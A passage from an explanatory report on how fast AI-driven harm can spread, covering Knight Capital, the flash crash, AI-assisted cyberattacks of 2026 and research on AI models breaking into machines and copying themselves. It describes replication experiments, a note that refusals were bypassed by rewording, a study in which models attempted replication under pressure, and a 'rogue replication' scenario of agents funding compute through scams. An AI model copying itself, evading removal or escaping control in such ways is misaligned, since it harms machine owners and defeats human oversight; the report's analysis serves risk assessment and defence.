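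Delay costs more if the harm per minute grows, as it might with software that copies itself. If the rate doubles every d minutes and people take T minutes in total to respond, then:

harm before a stop = starting rate × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Suppose a system starts causing harm at one unit a minute, and people take 45 minutes to stop it. If the rate stays constant, the total harm is 45 units. If the rate doubles every ten minutes, the total is about 312. Halving the response time halves the harm in the constant case, but reduces it by more than 80% in the growing one, to about 54 units. These calculations leave out the upper limit on real harm, which exists because the money a system can lose and the machines it can reach are finite.

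### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new code on seven of the company's eight order-handling servers but missed the last one. That server still had old code that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. From 212 small customer orders, it generated more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

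Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of a little over $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. These estimates are rough because the final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed its positions.

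Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up. They tried to diagnose the problem while the software kept trading, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old code began to misfire on those as well. In terms of the model, this raised the harm per minute while staff were still looking for the fault.

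An automatic halt would have made nearly all of this delay irrelevant. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. On average, the position grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the software within about a second. If Knight had still lost about 7% of the position, the loss would have been roughly $140,000. One of Knight's other trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

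The software that did this had almost no intelligence. But the damage was mostly financial, and Knight could stop it by disconnecting its own servers.

### The flash crash

A larger failure on 6 May 2010 involved many firms' software at once. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, including some 600 points within five minutes. It recovered most of the loss in about 20 minutes. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator traced the crash to a fund company that used a program to sell futures contracts (bets on the future level of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading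 volume, so the program sold faster.

Other researchers and the exchange where the contracts traded disputed parts of this account. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell, which suggests that they did not start the crash. US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose software had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but it is uncertain how much his orders contributed to the crash. Automated trading clearly made the crash faster, but it is harder to say whether it was the cause.

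The exchange's system helped end the crash by automatically pausing trading for five seconds when the futures price fell too quickly. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but most other kinds of harm can't be reversed this way.

Regulators then added circuit breakers, rules that pause trading automatically after a sharp price move. From June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes in a major company's shares triggered a five-minute pause. Regulators also tightened the older rules for halting the whole market, and these rules stopped trading four times in March 2020. But when exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015, the pauses made it harder to work out what some funds were worth.

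### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Knight's software and the trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are a better test for AI, because the attackers used language models to work faster. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in such attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, and had lowered their costs. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

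The best-known tool is ARTEX, which uses AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Its developer published it in July 2026, supposedly for companies to test their own security, and attackers were using it by August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, according to an FBI notice cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) points out that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average. The FBI also found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they were cheap, so the attackers did not need the most capable models available.

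Reported breaches rose sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com. It received 303 in September, according to Sada El-Balad's *اختراق بيانات 260 مليون شخص* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose about fivefold between those two periods, from 10 to 52. Of the 830 breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than 10 million each.

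These numbers do not measure attacks directly, because one attack on a cloud provider can expose many customers, and each may file a report. Investigators think AI was involved in many of the breaches, but the regulator's figures do not show which ones.

Most security companies also saw a rise, though a smaller one. In a Reuters survey of 16 firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), many firms reported handling 30% to 100% more breaches in October than in comparable periods. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous year. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level.

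The evidence suggests that speed and low cost can raise the number of successful attacks even when the methods are old. The evidence that they make the worst attacks worse is much weaker. It is also hard to isolate the effect of speed from this evidence, because the tools also help people with little expertise. ARTEX, for example, gives an amateur skill as well as speed, though it may add nothing to what a competent criminal can do.

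The surge in attacks also slowed the response. Sygnia, an Israeli security company, told Reuters that it had turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. The response-time model has separate quantities for harm per minute and the time needed to act, but here the time needed to act grew with the number of attacks because victims waited longer for help.

### Can defenders keep up?

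Defenders can use AI too, but they cannot automate their work as freely as attackers can. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes a post in which David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained why. An attacker's program can easily detect whether a break-in worked, and if it failed, the attacker has usually lost little. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad repair can cut off a company's staff just as an attack would, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. AI may therefore shorten the time defenders take to notice an attack much more than the time they take to decide how to respond.

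Speeding up the decision can also cause harm. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* suggests that several large outages in autumn 2026, including disruption to banks and US air traffic control, happened because organisations rushed out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks. The article offers little evidence for this, but Chismon had this kind of accident in mind. The NCSC is planning an automated national defence system called Cyber Shield, although Chismon calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

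Automatic halts avoid the problem because people decide in advance when the system should stop. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can stop their AI agents immediately, including by cutting the agents' network access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. But an automatic halt needs a trigger. Software can check a trading position against a limit thousands of times a second, whereas a person or another AI system has to judge whether an agent is doing something its owner would not want. If people make the trigger too sensitive, the agent will keep stopping for no good reason, and they may turn the safeguard off.

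Defenders cannot switch off agents that run on an attacker's computers, but they can slow them down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes limiting how many requests an account can make, which reduces the harm an agent can do per minute. Defenders can also plant decoys where no legitimate user would go, to get early warning of an intrusion and waste the agent's time. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes it easier to spot. But according to the FBI, attackers may reach their goal before anyone has organised a response.

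The most capable models might be harder to handle than ARTEX and a cheap model. But the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that even GPT-6 Astra's success against the simulated network did not show that it could evade a capable security team. He still advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days.

Some steps take just as long however fast the software runs. One victim in the Reuters survey tried to pay a ransom, but the criminals said they were too busy and asked the victim to wait. Laboratory work and manufacturing add many more delays, and each gives other people a chance to intervene. Delays offer less protection where computers already control machinery. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, gave examples including electricity switching, dams and factory lines in a speech reported in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Someone who gains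 control of such a system can shut it down within seconds, and engineers may need weeks to repair any equipment the shutdown damages.

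## Can AI systems copy themselves to other computers?

Some AI systems can copy themselves to another computer under test conditions. In experiments published in 2026, models small enough to run on a single chip broke into a second machine, installed a working copy of themselves there and had the copy do the same to a third. But researchers had told the models to do this and had given them machines that were easy to break into and that nobody was defending.

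Autonomous replication means an AI system gets a working copy of itself running on another machine without human help. Several developers once treated it as a danger threshold, mainly because copies are hard to shut down if no one knows where they are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the consequences to range from something like a nasty spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

### The stages of replication

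A system that copies itself has to get through four stages:

1. It obtains the model's weights.
2. It gains the use of another machine, by renting one or breaking in.
3. It gets the model running there.
4. The copy repeats the process from its new machine.

An open-weight model can easily obtain its own weights. This is much harder for a private model, which normally can't read its weights even though it is running on them. Getting the copy to run can also be hard, because the file is very large, the new machine needs enough fast memory to hold it, and the right software differs from one kind of chip to another. To act as an agent, the copy also needs instructions and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work.

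The system must get through all four stages to copy itself, so the weakest stage limits its overall success rate. A system that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes all four about 41% of the time, but if its chance at one stage falls to 5%, it completes all four less than 3% of the time. So a test that makes the hardest stage easy can produce a success rate far above what the system would achieve on ordinary machines.

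### What counts as a copy?

People use "self-replication" for at least three different things:

- **A model copies its own weights.** The new copy is as capable as the original and needs nothing further from it.
- **A model installs a different model.** A large model in a data centre might set up a small one on a cheap device, for example. The small model may not be able to continue the process.
- **An agent starts more instances of a hosted model.** The agent copies only its instructions, notes and tools to the new machine, which then sends requests to a model on a company's servers.

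*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that copy their instructions and notes to other computers without moving any model weights. The post points out that the instructions and notes take up very little space, while weights are hard to steal, partly because the files are so large. Such an agent can also use the best models available, and a comment on the post notes that it can switch models almost as easily as it changes its instructions. But it has to pay for a hosted model or steal someone else's access, and unlike an agent running on its own copy of the weights, it depends on a provider that can cut it off after noticing it.

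### The first tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made an early attempt to measure these abilities in 2023. It tested four simple agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time, on 12 tasks that a replicating system might have to do, such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat! Čínští vědci ověřili dva modely*, the researchers gave each model a command line, told it to replicate itself and added a little advice on strategy. The model had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them, and start the copy on the same computer or on one connected to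 it. In one case, a model tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer, which shut the model down.

In March 2025, the same group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, in tests that included prompts to avoid being shut down. In both studies the model already had its weights and a machine to use, so the tests mainly measured whether it could install a working copy. System administrators do this kind of installation routinely, and the models of 2024 could already do much routine command-line work.

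RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, covered more of the process. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 groups across four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new machines, and staying there for a long time. Black and colleagues tested five leading models, which succeeded at many of the parts, but concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

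RepliBench tested each part of the process separately, so its scores are easy to misread. In 15 of the 20 task groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 7% success rate per attempt is enough to reach that level. A system with a 7% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four about once in 40,000 attempts.

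### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the stages together. The researchers placed an agent and a set of model weights on one machine, and ran a web application with one deliberate weakness on another. They told the agent in a single prompt to break into the second machine and install a complete working copy of the model and its harness, then gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

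Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target. The researchers then used the copies made by the agents as attackers. These copies succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model less than a quarter of the size, succeeded in 33% of runs against the first target, using a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

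These rates leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. Counting those refusals, it succeeded in only 7% of runs. But the refusals would not stop a determined person, because Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and could get past them by rewording the request.

The leading private models improved quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

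Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, which makes it possible to see where the models failed:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | New copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

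Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but almost always failed to install the model. The improvement from 6% to 81% therefore came entirely from the steps after the break-in, which were moving a file of about 119 gigabytes and getting it to run. This work is long and tedious, and a small mistake can make the whole attempt fail, but newer models are better at completing it. The targets were too easy to show whether Opus 4.6 is also better at breaking into computers.

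The open-weight models are harder to compare with the private ones. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, but Air and colleagues gave them different harnesses, and the Qwen agent could hand the copying to a second agent with fresh working memory. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4's score of 12 out of 36 is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 50%.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine, copied its own weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each machine had a different weakness, which was not described in the instructions. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still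 working. This is the clearest demonstration so far of a model completing all four stages with its own weights, though one run is not enough to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. If each step had an independent one-in-three chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy to break into. The targets had none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders or limits repeated requests. Each held login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely keep within reach. The agent had the name of its target, and every target had chips that could run the model. On the internet, an agent would have to find such machines itself, and only a small share of servers have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding servers that are both suitable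 and easy to break into.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. In 2017, a worm called WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, though it had no intelligence. It could exploit only the weaknesses its makers had built it for, so owners could protect a computer by fixing those. An AI worm uses an AI model to work out how to reach and use each new computer, so fixing one weakness may not stop it.

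In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and smart devices. Each machine had weaknesses common in real company networks. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single chip, and it ran 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help.

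On average, the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The worm also used published warnings to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended.

The worm installed itself on nearly nine in ten of the machines it controlled, a much higher rate than most of Palisade's agents achieved. One likely reason is that it didn't need to copy the model's weights every time. It installed the model on captured machines with a powerful enough chip, and on weaker ones it installed only the agent software, which sent its queries to a model on another captured machine. Many copies therefore had no model of their own, and would presumably have stopped working if they had lost contact with every machine that ran one.

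The worm depended heavily on its harness. According to Guan and colleagues, a small model attacking computers without one repeats attacks that have already failed, forgets login details it has found, writes faulty code and loses track of which machine it is working on. Their harness divided the job into phases, stored what the worm discovered and gave the model technical information when it needed it. They argue that small models can already make good enough decisions and mostly lack knowledge, which a harness can supply.

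The harness makes it harder to judge how capable an AI worm has to be. The model was well below general human ability, but specialists had done a lot of the planning in advance by designing the harness. An amateur with the same model and no harness would probably get much worse results. But a harness is software, so someone only has to build it once, which is why Guan and colleagues have kept theirs private. They also left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long it would survive on a network with a competent security team.

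### Television boxes and a very large model

A worm that needs data-centre chips can spread to few computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and published the results in October. Their post drew wide attention because it suggested that small models might be able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes within months.

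Zhou and Freeman tested different parts of the problem separately. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and Google's own AI chips. A model could also improve by leaving notes for later copies of itself. According to Volný.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, its success rate at this kind of set-up rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The copies had the same weights, so the gain came from the notes.

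*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute, which is roughly a third of an adult's typing speed and a hundredth of the speed of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents. The experiment shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model, but the researchers installed the model themselves, so it does not show that the model could have done this on its own.

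Zhou and Freeman estimate that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device, and the smaller Qwen model 28 to 51 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An agent writing 0.39 tokens a second would produce about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours. An agent writing 40 tokens a second would produce that many in about 40 minutes.

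The experiment that came closest to replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent started on one machine and had to find the others, copy files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process by itself. Smaller ones could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

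GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so holding it would take more than 250 television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, even if all that memory were free. It ran on a separate server instead and directed the work from there, installing Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, on each machine. The agent also didn't have to break in, because the machines had an entry point that required no login. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

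Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed "no self-replication, no hacking and no agency", in The Dispute Index's paraphrase. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the agents had explicit orders to spread. He is largely right about the eight-machine experiment. Zhou and Freeman themselves say that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. But his objections about self-replication and hacking do not apply to the work of Air, Guan and their colleagues, whose agents broke into machines and copied the weights they were running on.

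Models with up to 30 billion weights failed Anthropic's test, even though Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself across four machines in May. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Palisade's targets were ordinary servers with powerful chips, where standard software for running AI models works well, and the agents could divide the job between them. Anthropic's machines imitated small consumer devices, for which much less of that software exists. How much ability a model needs to replicate therefore depends a great deal on the machine it is trying to use.

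Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate, and it relies on an index of general AI ability. Palisade's results suggest that the ability to self-replicate may not closely follow such an index. GPT-5.1 was more capable than Claude Opus 4 in many ways, yet it failed in all 85 of its runs, while Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36.

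### How much general ability does replication require?

A model does not need general human-level ability to copy itself to a computer that is easy to break into. Qwen3.6-27B is well behind the leading models of 2026, and even those have serious gaps. To copy itself, a model must work with files and software, notice errors and keep going for an hour or two. It doesn't need great insight, an understanding of people or the ability to plan beyond the task.

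In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the model to replicate. That is a fair test of what a criminal could do with the model, since a criminal would give the same order, but it is not evidence that a model would try to replicate without being told to. The evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had control of a group of machines and came under pressure in their work. They also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though success at replication in those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

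Palisade's targets were easy to break into, but that limitation matters less for the strongest models, which can break into much harder networks, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's tests. Even if only one machine in a thousand is as easy to enter as Palisade's targets, a system that can try thousands will find a few, provided that failed attempts have no consequences for it.

That proviso depends on the defenders, and none of these experiments included any. Each failed break-in may alert someone, and copying a model leaves obvious signs, such as a transfer of many gigabytes and a sudden jump in a chip's workload. To avoid notice, a system would need to judge which machines were safe to use and when to wait. No published replication test has measured whether models can do this.

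The models that are best at breaking into computers are also the hardest to copy. According to Nolan, some of the leading private models may have more than 5 trillion weights, about 40 times as many as the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests. Very few machines outside data centres could run a copy, and the system would first have to steal the weights from a company that guards them. Small models fit on far more machines but make more mistakes when breaking in. A person building an AI worm can compensate for those mistakes by writing a good harness for a small model, as Guan and colleagues did, or by having a large model direct small ones from a server. A large model acting without a person could also send out small ones, but it would then depend on whoever owns the server it runs on.

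## Could copies outside human control survive and multiply?

AI copies could last outside human control if they multiplied at least as fast as people removed them. They would need machines with enough memory to run a model, and would have to pay for those machines or use them without permission. Nobody has reported such a population, but ordinary computer worms have spread and survived for decades, so researchers know a good deal about what makes a population of software grow or die out.

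### Where could the copies run?

The memory a model needs depends mostly on how many weights it has and how precisely the computer stores each one:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often publish weights at two bytes each. Users can compress them to about half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 2 bytes per weight | Memory at half a byte |
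|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB |
| Gemma 4 (26B version) | 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |

An ordinary laptop could hold the smallest of these models in compressed form. The television boxes in Anthropic's October 2026 test had only 1 to 4 gigabytes each, according to Volný.cz, so even the smallest model would need at least two of them. Clark notes in *Import AI 467* that the model in Guan and colleagues' worm fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes.

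John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks the shortage of suitable machines makes a runaway population "completely unrealistic". He says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the smartest current models need huge data centres, and that few computers in the world could host them. This objection is strong for the best models but weaker for smaller ones, since Palisade had already shown in May that a model running on a single chip could copy itself across four machines.

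Household devices are far more numerous, but they provide very little computing power. Anthropic estimated what an AI model could do with a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled remotely) that infected more than two million devices at its peak. With 15 devices to each copy, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, according to Tom's Hardware. The fleet would have the computing power of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which were introduced in 2022. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 1,300 of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, which run a much stronger model. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the devices in the test shared a fast local network.

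### How would they pay for hardware?

An agent could also rent its hardware. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent might move to a cloud provider's machines. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for the machines might not know the agent was there.

At $2 an hour, a data-centre chip costs about $17,500 a year. A copy might earn this by selling its services on a freelancing site, a possibility raised in TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. But anyone can run the same open-weight model on the same kind of chip, so competition should push the price of the copy's work towards the cost of running the model. A copy doing honest work might therefore cover its own costs but have little left to pay for a second copy.

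AI agents could earn more through crime. In November 2024, METR described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which agents get hold of a model's weights, earn money, spend it on chips and run more copies. They might make money from scams, such as posing as a company's boss or supplier and asking for a payment. They would spread their copies across many hidden groups of computers so that the authorities could not find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to the copies multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

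Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to this kind of scam in 2023. If AI agents took 5% of that, they could rent more than 8,000 chips year-round, with about 200 times the computing power of the Kimwolf-sized fleet. Money could therefore support a much larger population of agents than television boxes could. Getting it would take more ability, though, because the agents would have to compete with human criminals who can use the same models. Renting would also expose agents to identity checks. The models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025 struggled to pass these checks and were poor at setting up agents that would keep running for a long time.

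Agents could avoid these costs by stealing access to a hosted model or breaking into other people's computers, but only until the provider or the owners noticed.

### When does a population grow?

Growth depends on the difference between two rates:

net growth = spread rate − removal rate

The spread rate is the number of new copies an average copy makes in a day, and the removal rate is how fast people remove existing ones.

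Suppose that 1,000 machines run copies and that, if nobody removes any, the number doubles every three days, or grows by about 26% a day. After 30 days it has doubled ten times and reached 1,000 × 2^10, or about a million machines. If defenders remove a quarter of the copies each day, the number is instead multiplied by 1.26 × 0.75, or about 0.945, each day. It shrinks by more than 5% a day, and after 30 days only about 180 machines still run copies. In the formula, the spread rate is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231 a day, and the removal rate is −ln 0.75, or 0.288 a day, so net growth is −0.057 a day.

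If defenders removed 15% of the copies each day instead of 25%, the population would grow to about 7,800 in the same 30 days. They would need to remove about 21% a day to keep it from growing.

Copies that spread more slowly are easier to stop. Defenders would have to remove half the copies each day to stop the growth of a population that doubles daily, but removing about 9.5% a day would shrink one that doubles weekly. Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to have "a doubling time of days", according to NDTV.

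Copies may multiply even more slowly than that. The estimate of 71 hours or more for Gemma to set up a model covers one box, and each copy of Gemma needs 15. If a copy had to work out the set-up afresh for each box, it would take about 44 days to create another copy, and removing 1.6% of the boxes a day would be enough to stop the growth. People might come close to that rate just by unplugging old boxes. But a copy could avoid most of this work by saving the steps that worked on the first box and repeating them on the others.

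Mirai, a botnet that first appeared in 2016, gives an idea of how fast defenders can remove infections. According to NDTV, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected homes, and 74% disappeared when providers did not notify customers. That means about 16.5% and 9% of the remaining infections disappeared each day. Quarantine would therefore stop a population that doubled every four days but not one that doubled every three. The figures leave out the time a provider takes to notice an infection, and an AI worm might be harder to remove.

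A population of copies cannot double forever, because it runs out of suitable machines. But a worm can reinfect a cleaned machine unless someone also fixes the weakness that let it in.

### What worms and botnets have done

The fastest large worm outbreak was probably Slammer, which spread among database servers in January 2003. The number of infected servers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them, within ten minutes. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and the compressed version of Gemma is about 35 million times larger.

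Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic it generated put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights. Nobody could have reacted during the first ten minutes. After that, it was fairly easy to contain, because network operators could block its traffic and restarting a server removed it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the outbreak.

Mirai spread to home routers, cameras and other household devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. It controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016, attackers used a Mirai botnet to flood Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites, with traffic. This made services such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users for several hours. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published the code, and other people have been building botnets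 from it ever since.

Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million Android devices by 2025, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, and briefly ranked above Google in a chart of the most visited websites. Volný.cz describes how boxes like these relay other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. Some of the boxes left the factory with an entry point that required no proper login, much like the machines in Anthropic's eight-machine test, so that part of the test was more realistic than it looks. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, reported that unknown parties took down Kimwolf's control addresses at least three times in December 2025. Its operators responded by moving to a system that is harder to take down.

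Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected millions of Windows computers, is the closest precedent for a population of software copies that nobody controls. Security companies and internet authorities cut it off from its makers in 2009, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later because their owners hadn't noticed the worm or hadn't bothered to remove it.

So software can spread to millions of machines or survive for years without any intelligence. But none of these outbreaks was a catastrophe. The costliest worm was NotPetya, which wiped computers at companies around the world in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a US government estimate. It spread to far fewer machines than Conficker but did much more harm because its makers designed it to destroy data.

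### What could an AI model add?

An AI worm can adapt to unfamiliar machines, so it could spread to more machines than an ordinary worm could. If it also found new ways in after defenders closed the old ones, the removal rate would fall.

A population can also succeed where a single copy fails. Clark multiplies the success rates for the three steps in Guan and colleagues' experiment (finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy) and gets about 37% for a complete attack. Yet the worm installed itself on 62% of the machines, partly because different copies retried the difficult machines with different approaches. Failed attempts did them little harm because the network was undefended.

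An AI model could also trick people into giving it access to their computers. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne expects AI worms to write messages that fit into a victim's existing email conversations, or to imitate the voice of someone the victim knows. Criminals already do this with AI, but a worm could do it on every computer it reached, using whatever it found there.

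These abilities make a worm slower and easier to detect. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take nearly an hour and a half to send the compressed version of Gemma. New copies could instead download the weights from a public website, as Tom's Hardware notes, but the download would be just as easy to notice. TechRadar reports that an AI worm would have to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden. A worm could avoid much of this traffic by running ordinary code for routine steps and calling a model on another machine only when something unexpected happened.

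Copies could also improve by passing on notes. In Anthropic's test, notes raised the success rate at setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%. If set-up were the only limit on growth, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, that gain would make copies spread almost twice as fast. A population that had doubled every three days would then double about every 1.6 days, and defenders would have to remove 35% of it each day, instead of 21%, to stop it from growing. But Anthropic tested only the set-up, and notes might not help as much with breaking in or avoiding detection.

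### Selection among copies

If copies carry different notes, and some notes help them spread or avoid removal, those notes will become more common. This is natural selection, and it doesn't require any copy to want to survive. Suppose that 1% of a population has notes that let it grow by 15% a day while the rest grows by 10%. Copies with those notes will make up half the population in about 103 days.

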